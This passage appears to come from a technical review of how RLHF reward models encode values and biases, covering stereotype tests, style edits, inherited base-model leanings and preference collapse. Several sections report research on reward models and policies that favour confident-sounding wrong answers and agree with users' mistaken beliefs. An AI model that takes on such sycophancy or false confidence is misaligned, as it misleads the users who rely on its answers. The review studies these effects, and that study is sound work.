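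This similar order doesn't necessarily mean that the models favour some groups' opinions. If a reward model gives every option nearly the same score, the formula produces a nearly even split, which will look closest to the most divided groups. Several such models would rank the groups alike even though none of them scored any option much above the others. Reward models do differ in how widely they spread their scores. In the one-word test, the variance ranged from under 0.001 to about 12, although those were different models from Elle's.

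Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one dataset, a typical item describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Unless the text gives further evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model never gave its highest score to that answer, and another nearly always did, even when the text settled the question. In a second dataset, two of the models favoured stereotyped sentences over ones that contradicted the stereotype, while several others showed no clear preference. These results don't show that reward models in general favour stereotypes, but a developer who picks one without checking could easily get one that does.

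Elle tried to tell reward models whose views to represent by adding a description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question that stated the person's group. Most models matched the target group's views better without any of these additions.

### Whether short answers say anything about long ones

Reward models train on full answers, so a single word or survey option is unlike almost anything in their training data, and its score may be accidental. A reference policy would also almost never give many of these answers, such as a fragment of code in reply to a question, and optimisation makes low-scoring answers rarer still. The order of the lowest-scoring tokens therefore has little effect on what a trained policy writes. Christian and colleagues accept that it is unclear how much their findings matter in practice.

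The researchers began testing longer answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to raise or lower its score. In the one model they searched, strings of code fragments again scored very low, and answers that emphasised the question's subjectivity scored well. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and a policy close to its reference model would be unlikely to write them. The researchers didn't extend the framing test or the comparison with people to longer text.

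*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection better because it tested full-length answers and varied values separately from style. For each of 24 prompts, GPT-4o wrote two answers that took opposite sides on a statement from the World Values Survey. It then rewrote each answer in 16 styles, combining high and low levels of verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The team tested two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges. Without information about the user, the models tended to favour secular values and verbose, confident language. When the researchers described a user who preferred the values of one answer but the style of the other, the models tended to choose the answer with the preferred style.

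Descriptions of the user helped here, unlike in Elle's experiments. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no description to about 75% with a full profile of the user's values and preferred style. Ghate and colleagues stated people's values directly, while Elle mostly gave a demographic label and left the model to infer the opinions. Four of Ghate's six models were also general language models, which follow instructions better, and the value descriptions helped the large ones most.

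So value leanings do show up in full answers, but that doesn't mean survey items predict them. Elle's models came closest to less educated Southerners, which seems at odds with a secular leaning, although the two projects tested different models and asked different questions. Surveys of people can also miss what matters in practice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, but its survey of priorities hadn't asked about length. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, while signs of caution were associated with almost no increase.

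Results from answers of ordinary length may not carry over to much longer ones. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models with high overall scores do significantly worse at judging long-form writing. Tests that use very short answers are most useful for finding suspicious weights, such as the low scores for words about minorities, that researchers can then check in full answers.

### Edits that change only the style

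Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to change one attribute at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one attribute, then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, keeps the side effects of rewriting from distorting the result. The study used 100 questions per attribute, and three people judged each pair. It tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used public collection of comparisons, and three general language models as judges.

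The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people favoured lists about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. Jargon and vagueness were bigger problems, with the models disagreeing with the majority more than half the time. Across all five attributes, the disagreement averaged 39%.

Such win rates show the direction of a weight but not its size. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.18. A reward model with exactly that weight would score the jargon version higher in every pair where nothing else differed. A weight this small matters far more in best-of-n sampling than in training with a strong KL penalty. But the reward models also had the direction wrong in many of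 the jargon test pairs, where most people preferred the plain version.

Researchers can gauge how much weight a reward model gives one feature by testing it against another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested length against correctness in school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, then with a wordier version of the same correct answer, at about 477. If length had no weight, a reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model from OpenAssistant did little better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short, wrong answer above a long, correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference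 for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

On a broad benchmark, however, the simple correlation between answer length and score was still positive for one of these newer models, at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model. A correlation across prompts also reflects the fact that some prompts need longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. The weight on length may also depend on the task, so the same model could reward a long discussion of immigration and penalise a long solution to a sum. Ghate and colleagues found a preference for longer answers on questions about values, and their models included two from the Skywork family, which also supplied three of Fein's five.

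The order of options in a question also affects which ones reward models favour. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around in multiple-choice questions and found differences of 2% to 28% between positions. The OpenAssistant model favoured the last option, and the newer models each favoured at least one position.

They also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how predictable the text was to one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, some positive and some negative. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the edits, because they didn't vary an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. If one language model writes better answers, a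 good reward model's scores will correlate with that model's style even if the style itself has no effect on them.

Edits can also reveal only the biases that researchers think to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead started from one reward model's scores for 50 pairs of answers, generated possible explanations for them, and used edited answers to filter out the explanations that failed. The remaining explanations included a preference for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The last would be hard to guess, since reward models usually penalise expressions of uncertainty.

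### Edits that test honesty and agreement

Hedging an answer that might be wrong is a matter of honesty as well as style. Fein and colleagues added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and left the rest unchanged. When only the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also favoured a wrong answer without a hedge over the same answer with one. Training a policy against these scores would reward it for sounding sure whether or not it was right.

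Fein and colleagues tested a reward model for sycophancy by having the user's message suggest an answer. They kept only questions that the model got right without a suggestion, so that following a wrong suggestion couldn't count as reasonable deference.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
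| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Allen AI model accepts nearly all right suggestions but also most wrong ones. When the user suggested the correct answer to a question the OpenAssistant model had previously got right, the model still switched to a wrong answer 40% of the time, so a bias towards agreement can't explain all its errors. The two larger Skywork models do best, but even they favour a mistaken user's answer about a quarter to a third of the time on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. Sharma and colleagues had found that agreement carried only modest weight in human choices, but that is enough to change the result when the reward model only slightly favours the correct answer.

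Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy of tone, meaning praise and enthusiastic agreement in reply to someone's opinion. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. But their choices differed from the human majority's on about 41% of pairs, not far from the 50% expected by chance, so they had learned little about when people welcome flattery. General language models used as judges chose the flattering version more often, in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

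### What carries over to new answers

A reward model can fit its training comparisons in ways that don't help it judge anything else. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of a dataset, with each comparison in 20 of them. If the models trained on a comparison predict the person's choice much better than the five that weren't, they have memorised the choice instead of learning a rule that covers it.

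In PRISM, the reward models learned which of the dataset's 21 language models people tended to like, and memorised many of the exceptions. That shortcut stops working when the answers come from a new language model, such as the policy in training. The shortcut wasn't available in Community Alignment, because all the answers came from one model. There, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the reward models memorising an accident of how the dataset was built. These people may also have wanted something different from the rest, in which case the reward models could not have predicted their choices from other people's.

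The reward models relied more on length and compliance when judging new pairs than when judging pairs from their training data. They correctly judged most unseen pairs in which people chose the longer answer or the one that did what the user asked, but they had to memorise many of the pairs in which people chose a brief answer or a refusal. Tests on the training data will therefore understate how much weight a reward model gives to length and compliance while a policy is being trained, because every answer the policy writes is new to the reward model. These findings are associations in small models, although a shorter run with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

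The way a model computes its reward also affects what it learns. In DPO, the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this with an ordinary, explicit reward model that started from the same language model and used the same data and loss. They worked out what one training step on a pair does to the score of some other answer. For the explicit model, with its internal representations held fixed,

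change in r(new answer) ∝ h(new answer) · ( h(preferred) − h(rejected) )

where h is the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and answer. These numbers largely capture meaning, so a new answer that means the same as the preferred one gains reward even if it has no words in common with it. The implicit reward depends on the particular tokens as well. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely at some point in an answer makes "certainly" less likely at that point, and a paraphrase of the preferred answer can lose reward.

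The researchers tested this with questions that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers all agreed and the rejected ones all disagreed. Both types of reward model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had in effect learned to favour agreement in the original wording and disagreement in the paraphrases.

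The gap was much smaller on ordinary data. After training on a public set of chat comparisons, explicit models were usually more accurate on new answers from the same source and on answers reworded or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which the chat training hadn't focused on, implicit models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues also ruled out a popular explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The models judged 99.3% of new examples correctly but couldn't produce a single such route. A DPO-trained policy's implicit weights can therefore look quite different from one phrasing to the next, so anyone measuring them needs to test each value in several wordings.

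## What a reward model inherits from its base language model

A reward model starts as a copy of an existing language model with a new final layer, so it begins with whatever that model learned from its original training text.

Much of what a reward model needs is already in its base language model. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used 400,000 comparisons to train a small scoring layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. It picked the preferred answer in 63.8% of unseen pairs, where guessing would get 50%. When they also adapted the rest of the network, the figure rose to 72.1%. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested how well a network's internal representations capture preferences. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.2%, and a reward model built on it scored 79.6%.

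The base model could therefore also affect which values a reward model favours. In the one-word test of 2025, Christian and colleagues found that base models accounted for about 27% of the variation in how much the ten reward models' token rankings differed. The model that favoured "love" started from Gemma and the one that favoured "freedom" started from Llama, although both had trained on the same comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated this difference further and recorded how it changed as reward models trained.

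### Agency and communion

The study uses two categories from psychology, agency and communion, known as the Big Two. Agency covers a person's own goals and achievements and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary that sorts words into the two categories.

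The researchers put 54 questions to the ten reward models from the 2025 test. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with varied wording, such as "What, in a single word, is the best thing in the world?" Four of the reward models are built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3. For each model and question, the researchers ranked nouns from the dictionary by score and took the median rank in each category.

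When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages differed by about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The two groups overlap a good deal, since if both followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group only about 61% of the time.

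When the question asked for the worst thing, the difference reversed. A general preference for common words, like the one in the 2025 test, couldn't explain the reversal, because it would raise a common word's score for both questions.

The leanings are also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, they had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

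The team ran the same test with a second dictionary, which covers five kinds of moral concern.

| Category | Ranked higher as the best thing by | Ranked higher as the worst thing by |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based | Gemma-based |
| Communion | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
| Care | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
| Fairness | Llama-based | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama-based | Llama-based |
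| Loyalty | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |

Only the difference in care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best, as one would expect of a value. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher on both questions, so these differences may have more to do with the words than with how much the models value what they stand for.

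Comparing ten public models can't isolate the effect of the base model, since their developers used different data and methods. Size is also a confounder, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### The same difference in the base models

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the researchers could run a similar test without a reward model. They took 82 nouns that are single tokens in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked them by their probability as answers to the 54 questions. When the questions asked for the best thing, agency words again ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions, which had not yet had any instruction tuning, showed the same results.

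The team also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. The algebra that DPO uses to find the reward implied by a trained policy works for any two language models, π₁ and π₂, as long as π₁ gives some probability to every answer that π₂ might give:

r(x, y) = (1/η) × log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x)

As in DPO, the last term depends only on the prompt and can be ignored. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the formula gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, even though Llama was not trained from Gemma.

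The raw log-ratio is a poor guide to what distinguishes the two models, because most tokens in a vocabulary have tiny probabilities that can differ by a factor of a thousand without anyone ever seeing the effect. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's,

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

An example with invented probabilities shows what this does.

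| Token | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| A code fragment | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | Almost 0 |

The log-ratio makes the code fragment look like the bigger difference, although neither model would ever produce it. Another advantage of weighting by the average is that swapping the two models reverses the ranking and changes nothing else. Weighting by only one model's probabilities would give a different ranking depending on which model came first.

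To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten authority words, such as "respect" and "obedience", then tried eight ways of scoring how it differed from the original. The weighted score and one other recovered the ten words best, and the researchers chose the weighted score because it is symmetric.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. The tokens that most distinguished Gemma from Llama were a piece of text formatting, followed by "Love". In the same comparison across 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

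The weighted score is no longer a true reward, since putting it back into the RLHF formula wouldn't turn Gemma into Llama. It can also pick out only tokens that at least one model is likely to produce, so it shows which common answers differ most but could miss a rarer answer that reflects a stronger difference in values. Some of the growth with size may occur because larger models put more of their probability on a single answer. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards generalise poorly, which is another reason not to read too much into scores for single words.

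### How the gap changes during training

To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The main runs made two passes through a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, in batches of 16, for a total of 9,578 steps. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

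The gap between the two models was widest in the first saved copy, where the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. It narrowed over the first four copies as the models moved towards each other, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. The Gemma-based model moved "choice" up its ranking and "neighbors" and "volunteers" down, while the Llama-based model moved "families" and "marriages" up and "accuracy" and "decision" down.

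Revel and colleagues compared a reward model before and after a round of training, and these runs show what happens between two such points. However, the results are word ranks, not value weights. A word can drop thousands of places among tokens with nearly equal scores while its reward hardly changes. The runs therefore show the direction and timing of the shift but not its size in log-odds.

They also leave out the first 1,000 steps, during which each model trained on 16,000 comparisons. A scoring layer normally starts with random numbers, as Yang and colleagues describe, so any preference an untrained reward model has is accidental. The systematic gap presumably formed during those first 1,000 steps.

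Razin and colleagues' formula for a single training step suggests how this could happen, since the change in a new answer's score depends on the network's internal representations. Gemma and Llama represent the same text differently, so training on the same comparison could raise the score of "love" more in one model and "freedom" more in the other. Christian and colleagues didn't test this and leave how reward models inherit values to future interpretability research.

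The levelling-off is easier to explain. One pass through the data took about 4,800 steps, so the gap stopped narrowing before the models had trained on every comparison once, and the second pass only repeated the same comparisons. The rest of the ranking was also settling. At step 4,000, about seven in eight token pairs were in their final order in the Llama-based model, and more than nine in ten were in the Gemma-based one.

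Individual words are less reliable than the medians. The Llama-based model's top answer at the end of training was "groot", which is Dutch for "great".

### How much preference data closes the gap

The researchers repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a separate public collection of about 850,000. The gap at the end of training shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of it. The choice of collection made little difference.

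More data also meant longer training, from about 1,600 steps for the smallest set to about 13,000 for the largest, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of data from that of training length. The plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that new comparisons matter more than extra steps. Closing the gap also doesn't prove that the reward models ended up with the raters' values. Two models can agree with each other without agreeing with people, and the study has no human ranking of these words to compare them with.

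Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons isn't a general threshold. The team trained another set of reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. In the Skywork run, the gap between Qwen and the other two models didn't narrow and may have widened. The gap was still there after training on 106,000 comparisons.

The other result comes from public reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained separately. The researchers found a striking gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based versions, even though these had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But Yang and colleagues' method deliberately preserves part of the base model. It keeps the layer that predicts the next token alongside the new scoring layer, and trains both at once:

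loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term rewards the network for retaining the ability to write the preferred answers, and α is usually 0.01. The model's Hugging Face page describes a second stage of training on Skywork data. Christian and colleagues say this stage used the ordinary preference loss. The gap may have survived because of the regulariser, but only a training run on the same data without the regulariser could settle that.

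Developers have good reason to use such a regulariser. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of reward models trained on 400,000 comparisons from 73.4% to 79.8% on an unfamiliar set of questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 40,000 comparisons, the gain was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. If the regulariser also preserves the base model's value leanings, developers who use it to improve judgement of new answers would have to accept those leanings too.

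So many comparisons are probably needed because few pairs in a general collection contrast independence with relationships. Targeted data can teach a preference with far fewer pairs. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) started with a reward model that had little preference about politeness, choosing the politer answer in 40% of pairs, and gave it a clear preference for politeness with 1,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues had needed only a few hundred to teach a preference for bold text. Christian and colleagues didn't try targeted pairs for agency and communion, so the 100,000 figure is weak evidence of how hard it would be to correct the leaning on purpose.

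### Pretraining, later training and full answers

The paper's title attributes the leanings to pretraining, but all of the paper's training runs started from instruction-tuned models. The claim that the leanings come from pretraining therefore depends on the word probabilities, which showed the same pattern in the pretrained versions.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from language models at different stages of training, using the same mix of about 350,000 comparisons for each. The three Tulu models among them are the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tests measured accuracy rather than values. On most of them, the reward model had to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

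| Starting model | Average score | Safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 82.7 | 61.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 89.8 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 86.0 | 62.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 86.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 on facts, 83.1 on safety | 68.3 |
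| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

The first five rows share the same pretraining, yet their average scores differ by up to 8 points, so a reward model also inherits from the later stages of its base model's training. Malik and colleagues note that the reward models' strengths tended to match those of their base models. Each row is the best result from several training settings, so differences of a point or two mean little.

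Malik and colleagues also tested full-length answers by having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever comparisons they had trained on. The base model therefore affects how a reward model scores ordinary text, but this doesn't show that a Llama-based reward model would prefer a long answer about independence to one about friendship. Christian and colleagues point to similar patterns in longer strings from the 2025 search, but that search covered only one reward model. A better test would be to write pairs of full answers, one about independence and one about friendship, and score them with the reward models from the controlled runs.

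Those runs used small models and LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns small adjustments to them. Training every parameter might remove more of the base model's leaning. Model size is less of a concern, because the public reward models that showed the difference had up to 27 billion parameters.

Christian and colleagues expect the leanings to show up in language models trained against these reward models, but they didn't train any. The policy and the reward model often share a base, so the same leaning could enter through both the reference policy and the reward. Choosing a different base for the reward model can make training less effective. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu policy with PPO, those built on Llama Instruct gave much worse results than expected from their benchmark scores, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the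 same pretrained model.

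## How optimising a fixed reward shifts the balance of values

The values a policy expresses can change a great deal even while the reward model stays frozen, depending on how strongly training optimises the policy and which answers the reference policy already gives.

### From a 60–40 split to near-unanimity

Suppose raters compare warm and cold answers that are otherwise equally good, and pick the warm one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores warm answers ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than cold ones. In the exact solution to the RLHF problem, each unit of optimisation strength η multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 1.5. The table shows the share of warm answers for three reference policies.

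| η | Reference policy 50% warm | Reference policy 20% warm | Reference policy 5% warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% | 29% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 75% |

The reward gap is 0.41 in all nine cases, but the share of warm answers ranges from 7% to 98% and matches the raters' split in only one.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule for two competing answers. The policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference policy's probability for it, multiplied by the share of people who prefer it raised to the power η. The rule also covers DPO. According to the paper, η is 10 or 100 in practice. At 100, a policy that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the cold one about once in 400 quadrillion times.

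Strong optimisation also hides how much the weights differ, because the policy almost always satisfies even a mild preference unless it conflicts with a stronger one. In the example from the start, accuracy had a weight of 1.39 and warmth 0.41. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are accurate and half are warm, independently of each other. At η = 1, 80% of answers are accurate and 60% are warm. At η = 10, nearly all are accurate and 98% are warm, so both values look close to absolute. The difference in weight then shows only when the two values conflict, where the policy prefers an accurate, cold answer to a warm, wrong one by about 18,000 to 1.

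### When concentration is wanted

Whether this is a problem depends on why the raters split. If they are comparing two solutions to an arithmetic problem and 40% miss the mistake in one of them, the policy should give the correct solution every time. Reproducing the 60–40 split would reproduce the raters' errors, so it helps that strong optimisation acts like a majority vote. If the raters understand both answers but want different things, the same optimisation removes what 40% of them want. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so the training algorithm can't distinguish them by the score.

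Even when raters disagree legitimately, matching their split isn't always better than giving the majority's answer. Suppose users split 60–40, as the raters did, each wants only one kind of answer, and the policy can't tell who wants which. A policy that matches the split satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, while one that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 60%. Matching makes more sense when people see many answers to the same question, or use the model to find out how opinions are divided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one, where it matters a good deal whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80.

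### Preference collapse and a regulariser that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually disappear, preference collapse. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a 51–49 split makes the policy give the majority's answer every time. With a weak penalty (η = 10), they note that any answer preferred by more than 70% of people gets over 99% of the probability. Under the exact formula, about 61% is enough if the reference policy gives both answers equal probability.

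A lopsided reference policy can also cause collapse, because an answer it never gives keeps a probability of zero however high its score. To see how common such lopsidedness is, the researchers drew two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from a smaller model, OPT 1.3B. The reference policy usually made one answer far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. However, the probability of a text shrinks with every token, so two texts of different lengths will nearly always differ greatly in probability. A reference policy could give warm and cold answers equally often overall even if any particular warm answer was a thousand times likelier than any particular cold one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how lopsided reference policies are between kinds of answer.

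Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term R(π) that makes the best policy match the reward model's preferences, meaning that each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r). For answers with probabilities πᵢ and scores rᵢ, the quantity to maximise is the sum of πᵢ × (rᵢ + R(πᵢ)). At the maximum,

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ × R′(πᵢ)

must be the same for every answer. In a matching policy, rᵢ is log πᵢ plus a constant, so log π + R(π) + π × R′(π) has to be constant too. R(π) = −log π does this, and the researchers prove that any other solution differs only by terms that leave the best policy unchanged. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The new objective is therefore average reward plus entropy, which is what standard RLHF would amount to with η = 1 and a reference policy that gave every possible text equal probability.

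Nearly all possible texts are nonsense, though, and the KL penalty had been keeping the policy away from them. Without it, OPT's perplexity, which is generally high for unnatural text, rose from about 7 to 2,344, and one of Llama's sample answers repeated the word "thank" over and over. The researchers then tried a conditional version that applies the entropy term only to text that is reasonably probable under the reference policy and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The gap between the trained policy's preferences over pairs of answers and the reward model's fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

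| Llama 2 7B, η = 1 | Standard RLHF | Conditional matching |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Average length | 108 | 254 |

A distance of 1.57 is still far from matching. Answers also more than doubled in length and became less varied by the researchers' measure, even though the method is built on an entropy bonus. The derivation is sound, but these runs are weak evidence that the method preserves minority views in practice. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer, so a developer would first need a way to identify those prompts.

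### Which attributes grow

With only two kinds of answer, the one with the higher score always gains. Real answers vary in many ways at once, and Shapira and colleagues derived a general test for whether an attribute becomes more common. Take a single prompt, and let g be a number that measures the attribute, such as an answer's length, or 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let E stand for the average over the reference policy's answers. The exact solution reweights each answer by exp(ηr), so the average of g after optimisation is

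E[ g × exp(ηr) ] / E[ exp(ηr) ]

Subtracting the original average, E[g], gives

change in g = ( E[ g × exp(ηr) ] − E[g] × E[ exp(ηr) ] ) / E[ exp(ηr) ]

The numerator is the covariance between g and exp(ηr) under the reference policy. The denominator is always positive, so an attribute grows exactly when answers with more of it tend to have a higher exp(ηr).

The test doesn't use value weights, and an attribute can become more common even if its weight is zero. Suppose a reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1.39 and length a weight of zero. Half of the reference policy's answers are accurate, and 80% of the accurate ones are long, compared with 40% of the inaccurate ones. At η = 3, the share of long answers rises from 60% to 79%, only because accurate answers are more often long. Longer answers during training therefore don't show that the reward model rewards length.

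For an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, the result takes a simpler form. If m₁ is the average of exp(ηr) among answers with the attribute and m₀ the average among those without it, then

new odds of the attribute = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Shapira and colleagues point out that the share of answers with the attribute hardly changes if the reference policy almost always or almost never gives such answers. This holds while m₁/m₀ is moderate, but at a ratio of 1,000, an attribute that starts in 1% of answers ends up in 91%.

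### Weak optimisation, best-of-n and rare high scores

When η is small, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, so the change in g is approximately η times the covariance between g and the reward. For an attribute that is either present or absent, only the average scores then matter. The attribute becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it on the same prompt. This difference in average scores is called a reward tilt.

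Best-of-n sampling has its own version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats n − 1 others with probability U to the power n − 1, which leads to

change in g = n × covariance of g and Uⁿ⁻¹

Apart from ties, this result is exact.

As η grows, exp(ηr) depends more and more on the highest scores, and a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with a mistaken user, and all score 1. The other half correct the user. Of these corrections, 99% score 0 and 1% are outstanding and score 5, so the average score is 1 for agreement and 0.05 for correction.

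| η | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 3% |

Weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic, but strong optimisation removes almost all of the sycophancy. With best-of-n sampling, this reversal comes much later, because the method uses only the ranking of the scores and can select a very high-scoring correction only if one is among the samples. In this example, 92% of the selected answers agree with the user at n = 4, 61% at n = 100 and 8% at n = 500.

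A policy could also become less sycophantic in a lightly optimised test run but more sycophantic in full training if the reward model hugely overrates a few agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues plotted one reward model's scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found that the distributions were skewed to different degrees, so average scores alone may not predict the effect of strong optimisation.

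### From raters' bias to a sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues developed these results to explain why sycophancy often increases after RLHF. Raters tend to reward some agreement with the user, and OpenAI blamed an excess of short-term feedback for the sycophancy in a GPT-4o update, but neither fact explains when optimisation will increase sycophancy. The researchers consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

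They then define a rater-bias statistic over mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind:

B = average over mixed pairs of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, B equals the difference between the average rewards of the two kinds of response. A positive B then means that responses agreeing with the user get a higher reward on average, and weak optimisation will increase sycophancy. B can be positive for users on both sides of a debate, so collecting prompts from both sides doesn't remove the bias.

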